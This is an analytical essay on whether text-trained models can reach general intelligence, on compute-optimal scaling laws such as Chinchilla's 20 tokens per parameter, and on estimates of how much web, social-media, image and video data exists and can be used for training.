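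Levine answers that text is a product of human thought. Whoever wrote a sentence on the internet had already looked at the world, decided what mattered and drawn some conclusions. A network that predicts the sentence can copy the results of that thinking without being able to do the same thinking from raw experience. Levine compares this to Plato's allegory, in which prisoners in a cave see only shadows on the wall. The shadows are the traces that human intelligence leaves on the internet, and language models reconstruct some of that intelligence from them.

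Levine thinks the abilities of language models don't justify concluding that the mind probably works as they do. The argument for that conclusion is that a simple algorithm which reproduces many of the mind's abilities is probably how the mind works, just as physicists trust Hooke's law of springs because it is simple and predicts well. But if language models acquired their abilities by copying the output of minds, their success is weak evidence that the same algorithm could learn from the world as people do.

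*Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper from Meta and New York University, uses the same allegory to reach a different conclusion. According to The Decoder, it argues that language models describe the shadows without having seen the objects that cast them, which suggests that adding pictures and video would help. Levine thinks adding video would not be enough if the system still couldn't learn from it the way people do. I find his explanation of the past convincing because it accounts for why text, which has far less physical detail than video, produced the more capable systems. His explanation looks weaker as a forecast about video, because the gap began to close within months.

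In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, on visual tasks nobody had specifically trained it for. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video showed a solution. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove items from a pile in a physically sensible order and complete symmetrical patterns. It solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

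Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text characters, but worse on 9 × 9 mazes, and it did poorly on mazes presented as images. A system that can draw a solution step by step seems to have an advantage on spatial problems.

But Veo 3 also relies on language. It follows written instructions, which a language model rewrites before the video generator receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudoku. However, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or robot navigation from the image alone, so the video generator deserves credit for those. The results also depended on how the prompt was worded. On random symmetry patterns, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 64 percentage points. Every task was visual,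 so this is a much narrower kind of generality than a language model has.

### Training on patterns that mean nothing

Lupyan et al. want researchers to compare networks trained on language with networks trained on none. Veo 3 can't serve as the second kind, but a network trained on cellular automata can. The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for determining the next colour. Some quickly produce a blank row or a repeating pattern, some produce apparent noise, and a few produce intricate structures that move and collide.

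Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained small GPT-2-style networks to predict how patterns generated by a rule develop, using a different rule for each network. They then adapted the networks to solve abstract reasoning puzzles and predict chess moves. Networks trained on more complex rules generally did better than those trained on simple rules, but extremely chaotic rules didn't help. The patterns don't refer to anything, so the networks must have gained something like a general skill at tracking structure.

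This counts against the claim that language is necessary for *every* useful reasoning ability in a network. It is only weak evidence against Lupyan et al., who make a prediction about distinctively human abilities such as analogy. Training on cellular automata doesn't expose a network to facts, motives or recipes. The network also needed further training for each new task, whereas a language model can often do a new task when given a description of it.

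### LeCun's case for learning from the senses

LeCun goes further than Levine. In a 2022 essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, which The Yale Review quotes, he wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". His main argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large model is trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much as the model.

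The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of learning. Most of what reaches a child's eyes is almost identical to what reached them a moment earlier. LeCun replies that this redundancy lets a system discover structure by itself, since nothing can be learned from pure noise. That is a fair answer, but blind children are harder to explain. They receive almost none of those 10¹⁵ bytes and still grow up with full human intelligence. Marjieh and colleagues note that people blind from birth can even have a rich understanding of colour concepts, which they must get largely from language. Blind children do still touch things, move around and find out what happens when they drop a cup. Their case suggests that the volume of visual data is not what matters, but some physical experience may.

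LeCun left Meta and founded a company to build world models, and in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Quartz lists other ventures in the same broad area, including Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates virtual worlds where AI agents can practise, and Marble, a World Labs system that turns text prompts into 3D environments. Because Marble works from text prompts, it is hardly a rejection of language.

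His own designs predict an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, works this way. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of footage from robots, after which it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. But its developers had to connect it to a language model before it could answer questions about videos. So far the approach has produced something like the physical competence that Lupyan et al. expect from systems without language, but not a generalist.

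### Brilliant at some things, poor at others

Tenenbaum thinks the abilities of text-trained systems are uneven, as we would expect if these systems struggle with things that people rarely write down. When OpenAI's o1 came out in December 2024, it scored as well as the top 0.1% of American students on the AIME, a very hard mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for eight- and nine-year-olds.

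Tenenbaum also cites a January 2025 study by Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models trained on both text and images could name the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgements of whether the stack would fall. Training on images as well as text had not given them a child's intuitive grasp of physics. These models are now old, and specific failures like this tend not to last, so they are poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

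The unevenness has lasted longer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. It did less well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% on its standard setup for comparing models. Astra was still much better at expert mathematics than at puzzles that ordinary people can solve, although the best ARC-AGI-3 score in March had been about 0.5%.

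The jump is evidence against the view that text-trained systems would stay stuck at such tasks. It doesn't show that language made them general, because frontier models also learn from code, images and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning might help with a puzzle that rewards trial and error. The software around the model also makes a difference. On the same day, the foundation reported 99.9% for Astra with a different setup, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context over a long game. The model was the same in both runs, so we can't credit the extra 37 points to anything it learned from text.

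Several possible causes changed together, so the final score can't show how much each contributed, a problem statisticians call confounding. To separate them, a developer would have to train otherwise identical large models, leaving out prose from one, code from another and images from a third, and then give them all the same reinforcement learning. Even then, the results for code would be hard to interpret. People write code and it comes with comments in English, but it is a formal notation, so whether it counts as language is partly a matter of definition.

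Older systems are better evidence here, because their developers had added less to the training on text. Llama 2 was trained only on text and had a usable map of the world. GPT-3.5, without any training on images, matched people's judgements of loudness about as well as GPT-4 matched their judgements of colour. Models of that generation could already translate, summarise, write simple programs and answer questions on thousands of subjects, though often badly. Because they had this breadth before developers added images or used reinforcement learning heavily, text (including code) is by far the most likely source of it. Later training seems to have improved the models' performance on hard tasks more than it widened the range of subjects they cover. An equally broad record of human thought in some other form might have worked as well, but people have never made one on anything like the same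 scale.

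## How much text does a larger model need?

If text gave language models their breadth, a developer who wants a better model needs to know how much more text to collect. That depends on how the developer divides the compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a given compute budget allows a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. Both extremes waste compute, because a huge network can't learn much from a few thousand books and a tiny one can't hold most of what is in a huge library.

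Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and saw between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. A short formula predicted their losses well:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants the researchers estimated from their results.

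E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term, A/Nᵃ, is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in language. The third, B/Dᵇ, is the extra loss from training on too little text to learn those patterns. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink. By the best current estimates, ten times the parameters removes about 55% of the second term, and ten times the text removes about 57% of the third. The next tenfold increase removes a similar share of what is left, so it reduces the loss by much less.

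### How the estimates changed

The formula overturned earlier advice from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model, and that the amount of text need only grow in proportion to compute to the power 0.27. On that rule, 100 times the compute requires about 3.5 times the text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

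Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so a model trained with 100 times the compute should get 10 times the text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

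Worries about running out of text depend heavily on this correction. A millionfold increase in compute would require about 42 times as much text under the older rule and 1,000 times as much under the newer one.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the older study went wrong by using the same learning-rate schedule for every run. (The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually reduce it during training.) Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and rejected it, because matching the schedule to each run made little difference. They reproduced the older result and then fixed its problems one at a time. On one dataset, the exponent that relates the best model size to compute started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the operations in the network's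 last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up phase at the start of training, which had used up most of the text that small models needed. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, the figure that Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

The newer study also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the study's data points from a published chart by reading each dot's position and colour, then refitted the formula.

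| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (unavoidable loss) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A (model size) | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B (text) | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| b (text) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published paper also rounded b to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit implies about 20, which is consistent with the researchers' other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

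The refit also makes lack of text look somewhat less important. Using the original constants, dynomight calculated that limited data caused over 80% of GPT-3's avoidable error. With the refitted constants, the share is about 69%.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The rule of thumb is D = 20 × N. Since N is then D/20, the formula for compute becomes C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which rearranges to:

D = √(20/6 × C)

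The square root appears because extra compute goes toward both a larger model and more text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 850 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. Multiplying 5 × 10²⁶ by 20/6 gives 1.67 × 10²⁷, and the square root of that is about 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 33 trillion English words. The model would have about 2 trillion parameters.

Minimising the refitted formula instead of using the rule of thumb gives about 36 trillion tokens for the same budget. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever counts they used. They reanalysed the 2022 experiments, so their result can't show whether the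 ratio suits newer network designs.

Better text may lower the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who found that fewer tokens per parameter were optimal when the training data was better. So 41 trillion is a reasonable central estimate for a conventional network trained on a single pass through ordinary text, but a developer with unusually good text might want less.

### What a ceiling on text would do

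Suppose the developer has the 41 trillion tokens and can't get any more, but can buy as many chips as it likes. It can then only enlarge the model. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts:

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Model-size term | Text term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.025 | 0.022 | 1.864 |
| 20 trillion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 0.011 | 0.022 | 1.850 |
| 200 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ | 0.005 | 0.022 | 1.844 |
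| Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0.022 | 1.839 |

The text term stays at 0.022 in every row, so the loss can never fall below 1.839, however large the model. A developer with ten times the text could reach a loss of 1.838 by training a model with 20 trillion parameters on 410 trillion tokens. This would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the same compute as in the third row.

By the same formula, a developer with only half of the planned 41 trillion tokens could still reach a loss of 1.864 by making the model about 2.3 times larger, which would take only 15% more compute. With a quarter of the text, it would need nearly three times the compute originally planned. With less than about an eighth, or 5 trillion tokens, no model of any size would reach that loss.

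These numbers are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The largest run behind the formula used 500 billion tokens, and the example uses about 80 times as many. The example's smallest model is more than 100 times larger than any in the original experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, which is more than the whole text term. With the original constants, the text term in the example would be 0.054 instead of 0.022.

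The formula might also have the wrong form. It adds the two terms, which implies that a lack of text hurts large and small models equally. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the effect of text depends on model size. In one set of experiments, this formula cut the prediction error by more than half for runs with more text than those used for fitting, but it did hardly any better on the most distant predictions.

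The existence of a floor is more certain than its exact height. The older formula of Kaplan and colleagues combines N and D differently, but it also leaves some loss that depends only on the text when N grows without limit. Both formulas assume that the developer doesn't reuse text to get around this limit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the 2022 formula treats every token as new. Training on repeated text still helps somewhat, and modeling its effect requires a separate scaling law.

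### Why developers use more than twenty

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of *training* compute. Running the finished model also takes compute, roughly 2 × N operations per token. A smaller model needs less compute to run, so developers often choose one and make up for its size by training it on extra text, which is called overtraining.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when training a smaller model on more text saves compute overall. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens for its users. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text to reach the same quality would cut the total compute for training and use by 17%. If few people will use the model, the ordinary rule is still about right.

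Overtraining raises the demand for text, but by less than the increase in tokens per parameter. If compute stays the same, using five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, because the model shrinks by the same factor. The budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would then train a model with 0.9 trillion parameters on about 91 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, the loss would rise from 1.864 to 1.867, the same as following the 20-to-1 rule with a quarter less compute, but the model would take less than half as much compute to run.

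Some models have been trained on far more than 100 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter* gives about 42 for Qwen-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in November 2023. Alibaba later trained all its Qwen3 models on more than 30 trillion tokens, followed by about 5 trillion of higher quality, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lists the conventional Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. In total, the largest of these was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter and the smallest on more than 50,000.

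Ratios like these can exaggerate the demand for text. Once a developer has enough text for its largest model, training smaller models on it takes compute but no additional text. Overtraining the largest model, however, does increase the total amount of text needed.

Extra text keeps helping at high ratios, but less than the formula predicts. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for their smallest model, and at up to 1,000 for the larger models they trained that far. When they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much additional tokens would help at extreme ratios. The smallest Qwen3 model's ratio is well beyond the range they tested.

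Letting a system attempt a problem many times could push developers further toward smaller models trained on more text, because a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the scaling law and found that the best model was then much smaller and trained on far more text per parameter. They trained such models, which did better than conventional ones given the same compute for attempting problems. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were easy. They also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which is only useful if something can pick out the right answer.

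### Networks that use only some of their parameters

A conventional, or "dense", network uses every parameter to process each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token. Each layer has 256 experts and uses eight for each token.

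This makes "tokens per parameter" ambiguous. M2 was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which is 127 for each of its parameters but almost 3,000 for each active one. Training compute depends on the active count. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) gives the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter for each token, which puts M2's training at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense network trained with the same compute under the 20-to-1 rule would need only 2.4 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of what M2 used.

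Some of that is overtraining, and some may be the right choice for the design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that, at every compute budget examined, adding experts raises the best number of tokens and lowers the best number of active parameters. If the best ratio for some design were 120 tokens per active parameter, for example, the budget of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would call for 100 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

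The same paper describes a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model with 6.1 billion while using less than one-seventh of the compute. It also had about one-seventh as many active parameters, which implies that the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. In that case, the design reduced the need for chips and electricity but not for text.

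*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked near the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the model's parameters, and fell on either side. It also cites earlier work in which tasks that rely on memorised facts benefited more from extra parameters and reasoning tasks benefited more from extra data, so the best ratio depends on the task.

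The amount of text in a token also varies. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best amount of text per token depends on the compute budget and gets smaller as the budget grows. A rule stated in tokens therefore means a different number of words in different systems. For the dense networks from which researchers derived it, 20 tokens per parameter still looks like a good estimate. For mixtures of experts, the evidence suggests a higher number per active parameter, but the studies don't agree on a single figure.

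### What a lower loss buys

The differences in loss in these examples look trivial. In the table above, even an infinitely large model could lower the loss by only 0.025, which would make the probability it gives the correct next token about 2.5% higher on average. How noticeable that is depends on whether the gain comes on common words or on harder tokens, such as the total of an invoice.

Loss is a good guide to average performance across broad sets of tasks. Sardana and colleagues found that their models' loss closely tracked their average score on a large collection of tests, and that each further reduction in loss raised accuracy by more than the one before. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the average error of two larger models with a formula linking error to loss, using experiments that took 20 times less compute.

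Average scores hide differences between tasks, though. Sardana and colleagues got less consistent results for individual categories of task, partly because small models did little better than guessing on many of them. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text in one large test set, and a much better MMLU average. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, which matter for general AI.

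Loss figures from different developers are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how the system divides it into tokens. They also describe a model at the end of pretraining, and later training can change how it performs. Roberts and colleagues found that their small, overtrained models kept their advantage after some further training on examples, even though such models are harder to adjust. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also change what a model does, and the scaling law has no term for that. Developers can use the law to estimate how much text they need to reach a given loss, but not to determine what loss general AI would require.

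## How much text is there, and how much of it can be used?

By the 20-to-1 rule, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 41 trillion tokens, and a developer that overtrains the model fivefold needs about 91 trillion. Nobody counts the world's text, so it is hard to say whether that much is available. Villalobos and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They multiplied the number of web pages by the average amount of text on a page, then reduced the total because much of the web is useless for training. Several of their inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

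### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They used Google's index as a stand-in and inferred its size from search results. Suppose a word occurs on one in every thousand pages of a large sample. If Google reports 250 million results for that word, its index should contain about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, from common to rare, using RefinedWeb, a public collection of web text, as the sample. The estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

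The method relies on Google's result counts, which are not very consistent. Villalobos and colleagues got their counts through an interface for programmers. Google's ordinary search page gives counts only about half as large for the same words, so using it instead could have halved the estimate.

For the amount of text per page, they turned to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and lets anyone download the results. Its average page held about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, so they used 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives:

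250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their reported median is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The difference probably arises because their simulation drew each input from a range, and some ranges are lopsided. For example, a token might take up as little as 2 bytes, which would double the total, or as much as 5, which would cut it by only a fifth.

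The same multiplication for Common Crawl's 75 billion unique addresses gives the published figure of 130 trillion tokens. This number is more practical for most developers, because Google has its own index but everybody else must use Common Crawl or run their own crawlers.

Villalobos and colleagues used the number of internet users to estimate how much text is on the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written at the same rate, scaled the figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a range from 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. It doesn't subtract text that people have since deleted, and they treat it as an upper bound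 on the indexed web.

None of these stocks is growing fast. Pages get 2% to 4% longer each year, but Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade. New pages may be roughly replacing old ones, since 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. Google may also be dropping its least useful pages to keep the index manageable. Villalobos and colleagues settled on a growth rate of 0% to 10% a year. Paying people to write more would hardly help. By their calculation, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

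### What counts as good text

A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, duplicated pages and lists of products, so developers filter it. Some filters are simple rules, such as rejecting pages that have too much repeated text or too few common words like "the" and "of". Others are classifiers, small models trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from examples that somebody considers good, such as encyclopedia articles.

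There is no agreed measure of text quality. Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if a model trained on it performs better, given about the same amount of text. This definition is sensible, but it means that nobody can determine a text's quality by reading it, and that quality depends on how the developer tests the model. For example, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a study from Apple and Oxford, found that selecting web pages with a classifier improved models' scores on practical tasks. It didn't necessarily make them better at predicting the high-quality examples the classifier had learned from. Training on the selected pages could even beat training on those examples. The study's explanation is that the classifier also rejects the weaker of those examples, so it is better at removing bad text than at finding text that resembles the good set.

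Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They base this on two earlier studies. In one, models did best after the researchers discarded half of a deduplicated dataset, which left 10% of the raw crawl. In the other, which built RefinedWeb, filtering reduced the data by about 30%. The range is best read as an informed judgement, because neither result leads directly to an upper limit of 40%, and the 10% is a share of the raw crawl, not of the deduplicated text.

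The indexed web holds about 100 trillion tokens of good text if 20% of it is usable, 51 trillion if 10% is, and 204 trillion if 40% is. A model can also learn from the same text more than once. Allowing for this, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without repetition, the overtrained model that needs 91 trillion tokens would use nearly all of the 100 trillion available if 20% is usable.

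In an earlier, much lower estimate from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, because they assumed that roughly half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The RefinedWeb project then showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated collections. This finding alone raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold.

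### Large models may need less filtering

More recent experiments suggest that the usable share of the web rises with the amount of compute a developer has.

Filtering helps at modest scales. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens from three popular web datasets did significantly better on eight common tests when the text was filtered than when it was selected at random. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) finds that larger training runs do best with a less strict filter. On a version of RefinedWeb, small runs did best with the top 3% of the text and larger ones with the top 10%. The best share grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.14. On another dataset, Nemotron-CC, the exponent was 0.25, and the best share for a run of 10²³ operations was 30%.

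If these trends continued up to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the best share of RefinedWeb to keep would be about a third, and under the formula for Nemotron-CC it would be best to keep everything. The exact shares are unreliable because they are extrapolated by a factor of 5,000 from a point that was itself a prediction. But it is plausible that the best share grows with compute. A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web and should choose the best part. With more compute, the developer uses up the best text and must either repeat it or accept worse text.

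Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of no filter. They took small random samples of Common Crawl, made filtered versions of each, and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time to find the lowest loss each version could give.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| Common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | 45.3% |
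| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

With a sample of 670 million tokens, a model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The tests measured how well the models predicted English, so they must have learned something useful about English prose from the pages that the English filter removed.

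Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added bad text, including extra web pages with the words in random order. Given enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these mixtures than without them. A jumbled page about France still contains "Paris", so a model can learn that the two are related. Strings of random letters did little harm to the larger models. Mohri and colleagues think a large model can keep the patterns of bad text separate from those of good text, while a small one lacks the capacity to do so.

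They expect false statements to be more harmful than nonsense. A model that often read that the capital of France was Copenhagen would learn the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, and a language model classified far more of the pages as supporting the correct answers than as contradicting them. This was only a brief check of a few subjects with rare keywords.

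These results don't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text needed disproportionately more training to outperform filtered text as the sample grew. With a billion-parameter model, it needed one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, and about ten over 10 billion. They project that the full archive up to 2023, which they estimate at 240 trillion tokens, would outperform its RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of today's largest pretraining runs, on their figures, and ten times what an existing forecast expects for 2030. The projection extrapolates from samples thousands of times smaller than the archive, which also contains many more duplicates, and this could weaken the case for using everything.

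If they are right, a developer with enough compute could eventually use an amount closer to the indexed web's full 510 trillion tokens than to the 100 trillion that seem usable now. For the next few years, 100 trillion is the better estimate of how much text is usable.

### Private posts, messages and email

Search engines can't reach most writing on social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much there is using data from a few large platforms. For each one, they multiplied the number of posts by their average length and by the number of years the platform had been busy. They then divided the result by the platform's share of internet traffic to estimate the total for the whole internet, assuming the rest of it had as much text per visit.

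The answers range from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. (Reddit is public, and they included it as a check.) The average they report is 760 trillion. It is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single very large value. They say these figures should be accurate only to within a factor of ten, and the arithmetic suggests they need all of that margin. Several of the published totals don't match the inputs:

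| Platform | Published stock (trillion tokens) | Stock from the stated inputs (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 68 |
| Instagram | 8 | 3 to 6 |
| Twitter | 17 | 12 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 3 billion Facebook users each write one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month for ten years. That comes to 6.8 trillion tokens a year, which they round up to 10 trillion. The Reddit figure is too high by a factor of more than 15. Recalculating all four figures lowers the average from 760 trillion to about 250 trillion tokens.

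Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a study of WhatsApp found an average of 5.66 words per message. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied by 0.8 when they should have divided. The right figure is about 7 tokens, which raises the yearly total from 165 trillion to about 260 trillion. Either way, several years of messages would exceed the entire indexed web. For email, they assume that people receive about 100 trillion messages a year, that only a tenth are unique, and that each unique one has about 50 words, which gives 625 trillion tokens a year.

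Developers are unlikely to get much of this text. Villalobos and colleagues point out that training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. They add that rival companies hold the data, so no single developer could combine it all. The text is probably also worse than web text, because a six-word message often makes sense only to its recipient. Villalobos and colleagues left all of it out of their main estimate.

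### Converting pictures and video into tokens

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 text tokens. They chose 30 as a middle value. One earlier study estimated that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens, while the programs that feed images into neural networks often use hundreds of tokens per image. People take roughly a trillion photographs a year, so ten years of photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens. This total includes photographs that stay on people's phones, so the public stock must be smaller.

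Villalobos and colleagues count each second of video as one image, or 30 tokens. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is about 950 billion seconds a year. At 30 tokens a second, ten years of uploads come to about 280 trillion tokens, but they report 100 trillion. They then divide by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic and report 1,350 trillion tokens for all video, but their stated inputs give about 4,000 trillion. Both of their totals are consistent with about 10 tokens a second, so they may have changed the assumption without updating the calculation.

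The error matters less than the choice of conversion rate. If nearly everything useful in a video is in the spoken words, each second is equivalent to only about 3 tokens, and YouTube holds less than 30 trillion. Depending on the rate, all the world's video could be equivalent to between about 400 trillion and 4,000 trillion tokens of text. The right rate also depends on the purpose, since a cookery video might teach a robot a lot about chopping onions but be no use for training a lawyer's assistant.

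One clear advantage of video is that people can make more of it with almost no effort. Factories produced about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would capture more than a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Telescopes and gene-sequencing machines also produce data equivalent, at face value, to about a million trillion tokens, but much of it is noise or repetition, and a language model may learn little from it.

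### Getting permission

Even public text may be off limits. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the crawlers their owners want to keep out, though compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented a rapid increase in such restrictions after AI companies began collecting web pages on a large scale. Automated visitors have become a burden for site owners. The internet company Cloudflare found that AI and other automated programs made about 57% of the requests to the sites it serves, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese article on the trade in second-hand books for AI training.

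A new restriction on crawling mostly keeps developers from collecting what a site publishes afterwards. They still have the copies they made earlier, so an older archive such as Common Crawl becomes more valuable as more sites restrict crawling. Crawlers can also ignore the restriction, which leaves site owners to rely on contracts, technical barriers and copyright law.

US courts have so far distinguished between training AI on books and pirating them. TMTPost describes the case against Anthropic, which makes Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought and scanned was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some uses without a licence. He also found that the company had infringed copyright by downloading about 7 million pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of a US copyright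 case, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026.

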